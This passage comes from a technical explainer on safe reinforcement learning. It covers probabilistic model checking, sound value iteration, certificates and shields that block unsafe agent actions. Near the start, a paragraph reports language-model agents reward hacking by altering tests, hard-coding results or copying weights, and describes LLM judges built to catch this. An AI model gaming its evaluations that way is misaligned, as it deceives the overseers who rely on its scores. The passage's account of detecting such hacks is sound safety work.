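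With a small model, engineers can look for such mistakes before building anything by computing the best policy for the specification and watching what it does. They would have seen the problem with the midpoint bonus in the first simulated flight. A formula can also be true only because its condition is never met. "Whenever the drone is at the midpoint, it eventually docks" holds on every narrow flight, including those that crash, because the drone never visits the midpoint. It is therefore worth checking that the condition is met.

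For language-model agents there is usually no such model, so people look for hacks in the records of runs. According to BlueDot, METR has looked for abnormally high scores, trained classifiers, and asked another language model to judge the run. In BlueDot's own replication, GPT-5 judged whether an agent had carried out the intended task or had bypassed it, for example by altering the tests or hard-coding the results. One task was to speed up a model's training without changing the resulting weights, and an agent could cheat by copying the weights. A judge can detect this copying by reading the code, whereas a score based on speed and final weights would miss it.

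Such a judge works from its own description of the intended task, which may also have gaps. It usually reads the record after the agent has acted. NIST, the US standards agency, asks evaluators to write scoring functions that capture their intent and resist gaming in the first place, and warns that this is especially hard when agents can run code. These agents may be able to access the scoring program.

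## Computing the probability that a plan fails

Engineers who have a model of an agent can compute its probability of failure without waiting for failures to appear in records of its runs. *Probabilistic model checking* takes an MDP and a formula such as $\mathsf{P}_{\le 0.02}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crashed}]$, computes the probability that the agent crashes, and compares it with the limit, here 0.02. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that LTL requirements and long-run averages also reduce to computing the probability of reaching certain states. For LTL, these are states of the product of the model and the automaton.

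### From the model to a number

Before doing any arithmetic, the checker treats the model as a graph and searches backwards from the crash along every transition with a nonzero probability. If the search never reaches a state, no policy can crash from there, so the state's crash probability is 0. For the drone, this applies to "docked", while "crashed" has probability 1. When the checker computes the lowest possible crash probability, it also assigns 0 to every state from which some policy is certain to avoid a crash.

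These fixed values rule out false solutions. A docked drone stays docked, so its equation would be $x = x$, which any number satisfies. Each remaining state gets an equation of the form

$$x(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation without rewards. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest crash probability that any policy can cause. At the midpoint the drone has no choice, so both versions give 1.1%. At the depot it can choose between this 1.1% risk and the narrow route's 5%, so the minimum is 1.1% and the maximum is 5%.

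No policy can exceed the maximum failure probability, including randomised policies and any that an RL agent might still learn. If the limit were 6%, the engineers could let the drone choose freely, provided the model is right. The minimum is the lowest failure probability that any planner can achieve, so the engineers can't meet a limit of 1% without changing the drone, the dock or the routes.

To extract a policy, the checker picks an action in each state that attains the minimum or maximum probability. The action that minimises crash risk is "wide". When maximising the chance of success, picking any action that attains the maximum isn't always enough. Suppose the drone can also hover at the midpoint, and the engineers want the policy most likely to dock. An attempt gives a docking probability of 0.989, and so does hovering for one step, since the drone can still attempt to dock afterwards.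 But a drone that always hovers never docks, so the checker has to choose a tied action that can bring the drone closer to its goal.

### Stopping too early

Larger models usually need value iteration, which starts with 0 for every undecided state. After $n$ sweeps, each value is the probability of a crash within $n$ steps. The iteration traditionally stops once no value changes by more than some tolerance.

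Suppose a drone circles a dock. At each step it keeps circling with probability 0.999, and docks or crashes with probability 0.0005 each. Docking and crashing are equally likely, and one of them eventually happens, so the true crash probability is 0.5. But the checker's first sweep raises its estimate from 0 to only 0.0005. If its tolerance is 0.001, it stops there and returns a thousandth of the true probability.

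The rule fails because the estimate can change slowly while it is still far from the answer. Here the remaining error is always 999 times the latest change. With a tolerance of one in a million, the rule stops after about 6,200 sweeps and gives 0.499, which is much better but still off by about a thousand times the tolerance.

Established tools had the same flaw. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran two leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on a small MDP whose correct answer was 0.75. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248. Value iteration that starts from 0 can only underestimate the probability. An underestimate is safe when checking a requirement such as "at least a 98% chance of docking", but dangerous when checking a limit on the probability of a crash. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, popular model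 checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about 2014.

*Interval iteration* provides one by running value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true value always lies between the two estimates, so the checker can stop when they are close enough. For a drone at the midpoint, the bounds on the crash probability tighten quickly:

| Sweeps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
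|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.09% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.098% | 1.171% |

Two sweeps are enough to show that the risk is below 2%. The circling drone needs about 6,200 sweeps before its bounds are within 0.002 of each other, and Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP took roughly 300,000.

Interval iteration needs an extra step if the agent can choose to stay where it is. When the drone can hover, the upper bound on its chance of docking never falls below 1, because hovering leaves the midpoint's value unchanged. The checker therefore finds each group of states in which the agent could remain for ever and merges it into a single state, keeping only the actions that lead out of the group.

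Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration often converges faster. For each undecided state, it computes the probability $p$ that the drone has crashed within $k$ steps and the probability $q$ that its flight is still undecided. The ratio $p/(1-q)$ is the share of crashes among the flights that have ended. The true crash probability of every undecided state lies between the smallest and largest of these ratios, so the checker can use them to bound the crash probability of the unfinished flights. For the circling drone, one sweep gives $0.0005/(1-0.999) = 0.5$. This answer is already exact, because there is only one undecided state and so the smallest and largest ratios are equal. On practical benchmarks, the average speed-up was about 20%.

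### Certificates that another program can check

Faulty software can give wrong results even when the algorithm is sound. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) lists bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party libraries as possible causes. It proposes that the model checker accompany its answer with a *certificate* that a much simpler program can check.

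A certificate for an upper bound assigns one number to each state. The checking program applies the reachability equation once, without solving it, and confirms that no number rises. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, each state's true probability is then at most its assigned number. To certify that some policy keeps the drone's crash risk at or below 2%, it is enough to assign 0.02 to the depot and the midpoint, 1 to "crashed" and 0 to "docked". At the midpoint, the equation gives $0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.02 = 0.0118$, which is below 0.02. At the depot, the wide route gives exactly 0.02, so no number rises.

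A certificate for a lower bound, such as "at least a 98% chance of docking", must show that the claimed probabilities don't fall when the equations are applied to them, and also that the goal can be reached. If a drone could only hover, its equation would be $x = x$, and a claimed docking probability of 1 would pass the first test. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank, which limits how many steps away the goal can be. Every state with a positive claimed probability needs a finite rank at least one higher than that of some possible next state. The hovering drone's only next state is its present one, so it can't have a finite rank, and the checking program rejects the claim.

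Chatterjee and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that valid certificates imply the claimed bounds, and generated their certificate checker from the verified algorithms. The certificates also helped them find bugs while they were adding certificate generation to Storm. Ordinary interval iteration gave many invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. Far more were valid when they rounded lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and averaged each new estimate with the previous one. This version and an exact method together solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

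### PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm are general-purpose model checkers. A user writes a short program that describes the possible actions and their effects, and the tool generates the states. Storm also reads PRISM's modelling language, which is a de facto standard.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Each roll of a die tells the players which fruit to pick, lets them choose the fruit, or moves the raven. The model has 22,469 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.63.

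Storm returns this policy as a list with an entry for every state, which is too long for anyone to read. Compressing it automatically into a decision tree produced 15 layers. Volk and colleagues then let the decision tree branch on which kind of fruit had the most pieces left, and searched for any good policy that fitted into a small tree. The resulting rule is simply to pick from the fullest fruit tree. The original list came with the same kind of guarantee, but a person who knows this rule can predict the player's choices.

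*A storm is Coming* (2017) reported that Storm solved 361 of 380 tasks from PRISM's own benchmark suite, while PRISM solved 346. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a 2019 competition in which Storm supported 96 of 100 problems and PRISM 58. On the problems that all four general-purpose tools supported, Storm and PRISM were about equally fast with default settings, but Storm was clearly faster when the settings suited each problem. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that by 2023 the competition had shifted to harder questions and richer models.

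### Too many states

Whether these tools can handle a model depends on its structure as well as its size. Ten million states were usually too many for certification in Storm, which listed every state separately, yet the Bluetooth analysis mentioned earlier covered more than ten billion. Models grow this large quickly because of the curse of dimensionality, which verification researchers call *state-space explosion*. Ten drones with four states each have about a million joint states, and twenty have about a trillion.

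*Symbolic storage* replaces the list of transitions with a decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated patterns only once. In the fruit game, a diagram with 946 nodes represents 44,954 transitions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that symbolic methods suited early work on distributed algorithms because those models are highly regular. The saving is probably smaller for a robot whose probabilities each come from separate measurements, because fewer patterns repeat.

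*Abstraction* merges states. If the ten drones are identical and it doesn't matter which is which, the checker has to track only how many are in each state, which reduces a million joint states to 286 without changing any answer about the fleet. The same kind of exact merging, known as bisimulation minimisation, removed 95% of the states in the fruit game. A coarser abstraction also merges states that behave differently, so it gives a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact answer. If the bounds are too far apart to settle the question, the checker splits some of the merged states.

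*Composition* solves the parts of a model separately and then combines the results. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) cites a method that joins small MDPs in this way. If a mission consists of ten deliveries by the wide route, the checker can solve one delivery and calculate that the chance of at least one crash is $1 - 0.989^{10}$, or about 10.5%. This works because nothing carries over from one delivery to the next. If the battery isn't recharged between deliveries, the checker has to solve the delivery for each possible starting battery level.

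*Statistical model checking* simulates runs and counts the failures, without building the full set of states. The number of runs depends only on the accuracy required. A standard bound gives about 18,000 simulated flights to estimate a crash rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and 1.8 million to estimate it to within a tenth of a point. Very rare failures require even more runs. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one flight in a million crashes, the engineers would need about three million simulated flights without a crash.

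Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the method works particularly well for models without choices and for requirements with a finite horizon. Choices complicate the method because each simulation follows a single policy, and twenty yes-or-no decisions allow over a million policies. Without a finite horizon, it is unclear when to end a run. If the simulator stopped the circling drone after 100 steps, 90% of its flights would still be undecided.

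### Plans for real robots

Office robots have used plans computed in this way. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, represent a building as a map of locations and connections. They use the robot's experience to estimate how likely it is to get through each connection at a given time of day, and how long that takes. An extended version of PRISM then computes a policy that, in strict order of priority, maximises the chance of completing the task, does as much of it as possible if the whole task becomes impossible, and minimises the time taken.

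In a simulated example, a robot had to visit three rooms without ever blocking a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. The direct way along one corridor had a 20% chance of leaving the robot at the fire exit, so the robot took a detour under the computed policy. It completed the task with probability 0.729, the chance that all three doors were open, in an expected 17.27 seconds. Taking the direct way even once would have lowered that probability to 0.58.

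The second aim makes it predictable what the robot will do after a setback. A policy that only maximised the chance of completing the task did not specify what to do once the robot found a closed door, so the robot stopped. With the full set of aims, the robot went on to the nearest room it hadn't visited.

Lacerda and colleagues also check the finished policy. The Markov chain it induces usually has far fewer reachable states than the MDP, so answering further questions about the policy takes little computation. In the example, a successful run takes 18.27 seconds on average and an unsuccessful one 14.58, because closed doors leave the robot with less to do. A scheduler can use these separate figures to decide when to give the robot its next task.

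The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees* reports that robots using these techniques worked autonomously for more than a year in total across several deployments. That total includes failures and human assistance, because a monitoring component helped the robots recover from failed movements, for example by asking people for help.

Underwater vehicles have less computing power and no satellite positioning while submerged. Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*, planned for a small vehicle that uses sound to collect data from sensors. Without outside help, the error in such a vehicle's estimated position can reach 10% to 30% of the distance travelled. They defined underwater locations by which sensors the vehicle could communicate with, which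 it can check by signalling to them. This turned the problem into an ordinary MDP. Treating the vehicle's position as hidden would have led to a POMDP that was too hard to solve in advance.

They estimated the MDP's transition probabilities from simulated journeys, solved the MDP on shore to maximise the expected value of the data collected within a time limit, and loaded the policy onto the vehicle as a lookup table. In a trial at Loch Ness with five sensors, four surface waypoints and six underwater ones, the vehicle outperformed hand-written rules of the kind used in earlier missions. The trial is evidence that the model was good enough to produce better plans, but not that its individual probabilities were accurate.

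### What a computed probability asserts

A result from a model checker, such as the 1.1% probability, depends on the agent and its surroundings behaving as the model describes. A certificate can leave almost no doubt that the result follows from the model, but it doesn't test whether the model is accurate. Even in the work of Chatterjee and colleagues, the program that translates the user's description into an MDP is unverified.

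Small errors in the model can matter more than the choice of policy. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable chance of winning then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, and this uncertainty affected the result much more than the player's strategy did.

The structure of a model can also be wrong. The office robot's probability of 0.729 is based on the assumption that the three doors open and close independently. If they are always open or closed together, for instance because everyone goes to the same meeting, the chance that all three are open is 0.9, even though the figure for each door was correct.

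A result also covers only the model that the tool checked. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations make a randomised network algorithm slowest to recover from errors. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that model checking supported the conjecture, but a proof took more than ten years to find. Checking networks of particular sizes couldn't establish the claim for every size, just as verifying a model of ten drones doesn't cover a fleet that later grows to eleven.

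## Shields: blocking unsafe actions during learning and use

A model checker can show that 5% of narrow flights crash, but a drone that is still learning will take the narrow route whenever it estimates that route to be better. A *shield* prevents this. It checks each action against a model of the environment before the drone carries it out, and allows only actions that are safe according to the model.

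Penalties and constraints influence what an agent learns, but they don't stop it from taking a dangerous action during training, and a judge that reads the records of finished runs comes too late. A shield intervenes between the decision and the action, from the first training flight onwards. (Rule filters on the tool calls of language-model agents, which a later section covers, intervene at the same point.)

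Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea into RL in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They point out that a shield can be simple even if the learner is too complicated to analyse, because the shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions.

### Before the choice or after it

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Neither interferes with an agent that would choose only safe actions.

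Pre-shields are easy to add to algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and both DQN and PPO have versions that do. The agent then picks the best of the remaining actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm but can mislead the learner. Suppose a drone that uses Q-learning chooses the narrow route, the shield sends it along the wide one, and the flight earns a reward of about 88. If the drone records this as the value of "narrow", it will keep choosing the narrow route and learn nothing about the wide one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends crediting the reward to the action the drone actually took. It also suggests that the replacement should be similar to the agent's choice, or be its second choice, because arbitrary replacements slow exploration.

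If the shield stays the same throughout, any algorithm that converges in an MDP still converges, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. The agent finds a good policy for that combined MDP, but the policy may be dangerous without the shield.

### Shields that allow no risk

An *absolute shield* comes from solving a *safety game*, a two-player game in which an opponent picks the outcome of each action. The backward search described earlier finds all *dangerous* states, those from which the opponent can force a failure. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

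*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the search with a drone that flies between buildings on a grid, where the wind may push it diagonally. One cell is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into a building whether it flies north or east. The first round of the search finds cells like this one. The second and third rounds find cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so a shield that checked only the next step would intervene too late.

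Once the search is complete, however, the shield only has to check one step at a time and doesn't need a record of earlier steps, because an agent in the winning region can always stay there.

The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the parcel's destination. Such shields can handle environments with billions of states, but an absolute shield would never let the example drone take off.

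### Shields that allow some risk

A *probabilistic shield* allows an action if the probability of failure within a horizon of $h$ steps is at most a threshold $\epsilon$, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action. The value iteration from the previous section, starting from zero, gives this probability after $h$ sweeps. An early application, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), used a horizon of ten steps for the arcade game PAC-MAN and a warehouse.

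Suppose the drone's battery lasts forty steps and the threshold is 3%. The shield blocks the narrow route, which has a 5% crash risk, and allows the wide route, where the risk is 1.1%.

An infinite horizon would make the shield almost as strict as an absolute one, because in a system that runs for ever, even a tiny risk per step eventually leads to a failure. But a short horizon can miss dangers that lie further ahead. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in two simulated tasks with a threshold of 5%. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in.

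| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, a horizon of 75 steps gave no more protection than one of 6, because the only decision that matters comes at the start. In gravity, each increase in the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

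The shield can also use intervals instead of exact probabilities and judge each action by its worst case. Under the interval model from earlier, the wide route's worst-case crash risk is 3.5%, and the narrow route's risk is at least 5%. Both exceed a 3% threshold, so the shield permits neither route. The true risk of the wide route may still be 1.1%, in which case the shield grounds the drone only because the engineers have too little data.

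Designers therefore have to decide what happens when every action fails the test. The drone could brake or land, if the model includes such an action. Brorholt and colleagues instead allow the safest action and any others that are almost as safe. In this example, the shield would allow the wide route, but it would no longer guarantee that the risk is below 3%.

### How permitted risks add up

A shield that judges each step separately has a more basic flaw. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent takes four steps, choosing action A or the riskier action B at each, and must keep its probability of failure at or below 10%. It meets this requirement if it takes B at most once.

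Suppose B fails with probability 10% and A never fails. Before the first step, the shield allows B, because the agent could take A from then on and keep its total risk at 10%. If the agent survives, the shield makes the same calculation at the second step and allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, although the shield allowed every step.

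The shield could block B for any agent that has already taken it once. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues against such rules because they tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict an agent for past risks that did it no harm. It therefore favours judging each step afresh. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also disregard past risks, to keep the computation tractable. This may suit an operator who wants to limit risk from the present moment onwards, but the neighbours in our example want a limit on how many flights crash, which a step-by-step threshold doesn't provide.

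Even a shield that remembers the whole run can't do everything an absolute shield does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave alone every policy that meets it. In the proof, the risk limit is 50% and the agent enters one of two states with equal probability. In each state, it can take a safe action or one that is certain to fail. An agent that takes the failing action in only one state meets the limit, while one that takes it in both always fails.

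If the agent is in the first state and chooses the fatal action, the run so far doesn't show what it would have done in the second. A shield that allows the fatal action in both states fails to stop the agent that always fails, but blocking the action in either state interferes with an agent that would have met the limit.

Heck and colleagues tried several compromises. A pessimistic shield uses the worst case for the runs that didn't happen. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that an absolute shield would. An optimistic shield uses the best case and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. They also built safe shields that gradually allow more actions as they process records of past runs, though these may need a great many records.

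### A risk budget for the whole run

The agent can also commit in advance to how it will divide the permitted risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget $y$, which starts at the overall limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action $a$, it also chooses a budget $y(s')$ for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

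$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, y(s') \le y \quad \text{and} \quad y(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest failure probability achievable from $s'$, and equals 1 if $s'$ is a failure. If the agent chooses at random, the first condition applies to the average over its actions.

The first condition ensures that the average budget over all possible runs never rises. Every failed run has a budget of 1 and no run has a negative budget, so the probability of failure can't exceed the average budget, and therefore can't exceed the limit set at the start. The second condition ensures that the agent always has an acceptable next move. This requires $\beta$ to pass the same test as the upper-bound certificates in the previous section. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed $\beta$ with interval iteration.

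In the four-step example, the budget starts at 0.1. After taking B, the agent fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues with some budget $y'$, so the first condition requires $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,y' \le 0.1$. The only solution is $y' = 0$, so the shield refuses B from then on. The method also works in the two-state example, because the agent must choose in advance which state gets the larger budget.

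With a limit of 3%, the budget rule allows the drone to use the biased coin toss from the section on constraints, whereas a step-by-step shield with a threshold of 3% would forbid the narrow route altogether.

The budget can also permit high-risk actions after bad luck. If the drone takes the wide route with its full budget of 3%, an attempt to dock must satisfy $0.01 + 0.09\,y' \le 0.03$, where $y'$ is its budget if a gust pushes it back. The 90% of attempts that succeed use none of the budget, so $y'$ can be as high as 22%. After being pushed back, the drone could therefore try a manoeuvre with a 20% crash risk without breaking the limit for the whole flight. To prevent this, engineers need a step-by-step threshold as well.

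Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO on six tasks, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pacman whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agents stayed within the limits during and after training. Two standard methods for constrained problems, one of them Lagrangian, seemed to learn the constraints but earned considerably less reward. The shield slowed learning where the obvious path was unsafe. Unshielded PPO quickly learned to cross a field of lava in a straight line, while the shielded agent took much longer to find the bridge or the way round.

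The guarantee requires correct probabilities for everything relevant to safety.

### Two experiments with delivery drones

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two experiments on simulated drones, both with pre-shields. In the first, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield was absolute and treated the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The agent received a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step.

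In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But the shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of this task, and the shield handled it, so the gain in speed may be smaller on tasks where safety is easy and the rest is difficult.

In the second experiment, the only hazards were buildings and wind. Each grid cell had its own wind direction, and the wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%. The probabilistic shields looked 20 steps ahead and had thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

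| Shield | Route the drone learned |
|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building |
| Threshold 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, but slightly further away from them |
| Threshold 0 | All the way round the building |

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. Allowing a little risk kept the useful route open. Both experiments used simulations that the shields' models described well, so they show how a shield affects learning but not how well it works when its model is wrong.

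### When the agent can't see the state

A shield for a POMDP could use the agent's belief, but this requires correct transition and sensor probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the *belief support*, the set of states the agent might be in. The shield can update this set knowing only which transitions and observations are possible. It allows an action if the agent can still be certain of avoiding failure, and of being able to reach its goal, whatever it observes next. Probabilities are unnecessary because a plan that is certain to succeed works for every belief with the same support.

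They tested this on six grid tasks, such as evading a moving robot or reaching a goal past hidden obstacles. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. In two of the settings, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with decreasing probability. Each episode could contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six tasks.

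| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The effect of sudden removal shows that the agents had come to rely on the shield. Gradual removal worked much better but didn't eliminate violations, so it suits cases where the shield was stricter than necessary and an occasional violation is tolerable. Carr and colleagues also found that giving the agent the belief support without the shield didn't make it safe, because information about where it might be doesn't prevent it from trying a dangerous action.

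Discarding the probabilities can make the shield too restrictive. The drone's unreliable wind sensor never rules out either calm or gusty air, so the belief support is the same after ten reports of calm air as after ten reports of gusts. Since an attempt to dock can fail in both conditions, the shield would always block it.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Engineers who have data but no reliable probabilities can estimate the probabilities and build a shield from the estimates. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested this approach by sampling each action in each state of several simulated tasks between 10 and 20,000 times. The shields often allowed more risk than permitted when the number of samples was small or moderate.

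Their own method puts an interval around each estimate, so that with 95% confidence all the true probabilities lie inside (a later section explains such bounds). It then applies the budget rule to the worst distribution within the intervals. They prove that, with the same confidence, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit in the real environment. The shield also rules out as little as possible, given the intervals. In the experiments, the robust shields stayed within their limits. As the number of samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those of an agent with a perfect model. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to measure a violation rate of a few per cent, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

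With too few samples, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sometimes couldn't build a shield, for the same reason that the interval model left the drone with no route at a 3% threshold. The method also needs samples of dangerous actions. They got these from a simulator, but engineers without one would have to fly the narrow route many times before they had a shield.

Brorholt and colleagues address this problem by building the shield while the agent learns. They assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first almost every action looks unsafe because the intervals are wide. A cautious shield can't distinguish actions that are risky according to the data from actions the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data needed to identify the safe ones.

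This can even make the agent less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the intervals along it became narrow. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although untried routes might have been safer.

Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens on 5% of steps. In two of the five tasks, agents that explored only within the shield settled for the first acceptable route and missed better ones. But an agent that sometimes ignores its shield isn't safe during learning, which defeats the shield's original purpose. An optimistic shield, which allows an action until there is evidence that it is unsafe, has the same drawback.

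The conflict disappears only if the data already exist. Galesloot and colleagues compute their shield from a fixed set of records that an earlier policy produced, so the agent doesn't explore. In most of their tests the shield prevented unsafe policies, and it helped most when there were few records.

### Falling back on a trusted controller

Drones and robots move through continuous space, where a shield can't list the states. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a simple backup controller instead. They assume that the engineers already have this controller and a region that it never leaves once it is inside. At each step the shield asks whether the agent could take its chosen action and then return safely to that region under the backup controller. If so, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise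 the backup controller takes over. (Barrier functions, which the next section covers, offer another way to keep a continuous system within safe bounds.)

The shield has to predict this return without knowing the system's exact dynamics. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state along with a margin of error, which is wide where data are scarce. The shield calculates how the error grows over the steps of the return and checks that the whole range of likely positions stays safe. Simulating many returns would be far slower. By a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite, checking for a risk of one in 100,000 with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 simulations per action. (Their own figure of 46,000 seems to be missing a zero.)

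They limit the total risk by adding up the risks permitted at each step. This avoids the flaw in the four-step example, but it makes the guarantee weak over long runs. A limit of one in 10,000 per step, over 1,000 steps, guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe.

The results below are averages over five runs at the end of training. The comparison is with a Lagrangian version of PPO, which doesn't have the advantage of a backup controller.

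| Task | Shielded: return | Shielded: safe | Lagrangian: return | Lagrangian: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 | 100% | 73.2 | 88% |
| Balance a pole on a cart at a target speed | 30.7 | 100% | 171.0 | 81% |
| Reach a target past an awkward obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 1,000 | 100% | 624 | 0% |

By the end of training, the shielded agents committed no safety violations on any of the ten tasks, though some occurred early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its errors. The learned policies were still unsafe without the shield.

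The hopping robot's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the backup controller took over at all 1,000 steps. The return of 1,000 is exactly the reward for staying upright, so the robot apparently learned to hop no better than a robot that stands still. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the small region for which they could verify it. They also derived that controller from the simulator's dynamics, which engineers couldn't do for a system whose dynamics are unknown.

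### Wrong models and goals that can wait

Shields differ in how accurate their models must be. An absolute shield is unaffected by wrong probabilities but fails if the model omits something that can happen, such as a crane swinging across the route. A probabilistic shield also needs correct probabilities. A robust shield needs only intervals that contain the true probabilities, but the data used to estimate them must still represent the conditions in which the agent works. No shield can correct perception errors, such as classifying a building in a camera image as open sky.

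Some methods learn risk estimates instead of requiring a full model. *ProSh* (2025) learns a function that estimates the risk of each action, so its guarantee depends on that function's accuracy. Its theory also focuses on deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, which avoids the short-sightedness of checking one step at a time. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without reducing performance. Such methods may be useful where no model exists, but engineers have to establish how accurate the learned estimates are before relying on any risk limit based on them.

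Shields also have difficulty with goals that the agent must eventually reach. A shield would never block a drone from hovering at the midpoint, because the drone could always dock later. It can block actions that would make docking impossible, such as using up the battery, but this doesn't make the drone dock. Carr and colleagues prove that in their setting the agent will reach its goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every permitted action, as agents that explore at random do. However, the proof gives no limit on how long this will take. In the robot-evasion task, an agent that chose at random among the permitted actions reached the goal in only 8% of episodes.

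A shield that forces the agent towards its goal must eventually intervene, even though the agent might have headed there by itself a moment later. *Follow the STARs* (2025) develops shields for this wider class of requirements, including "return to the depot again and again".

A deadline makes the problem easier, because missing it is a failure that a shield can look ahead to. Suppose the drone must have at least a 98% chance of docking before its battery runs out. Two attempts give it a 98.1% chance, while one gives it only 90%. The shield can therefore let the drone hover until the battery has just enough charge left for two attempts, and then require it to start docking.

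## Proving properties of neural network policies

A neural network that steers a drone takes inputs from a continuous range, so engineers can't test them all and may miss dangerous ones. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents with PPO to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and picked the five best. None collided in 100 random trials. But a *verifier*, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, found inputs that led each of them to act unsafely. A hundred trials, like a planner's simulated runs, can easily miss a rare failure.

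Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish three questions that people ask about such a policy:

- Can the network choose a forbidden action for any input in a given region?
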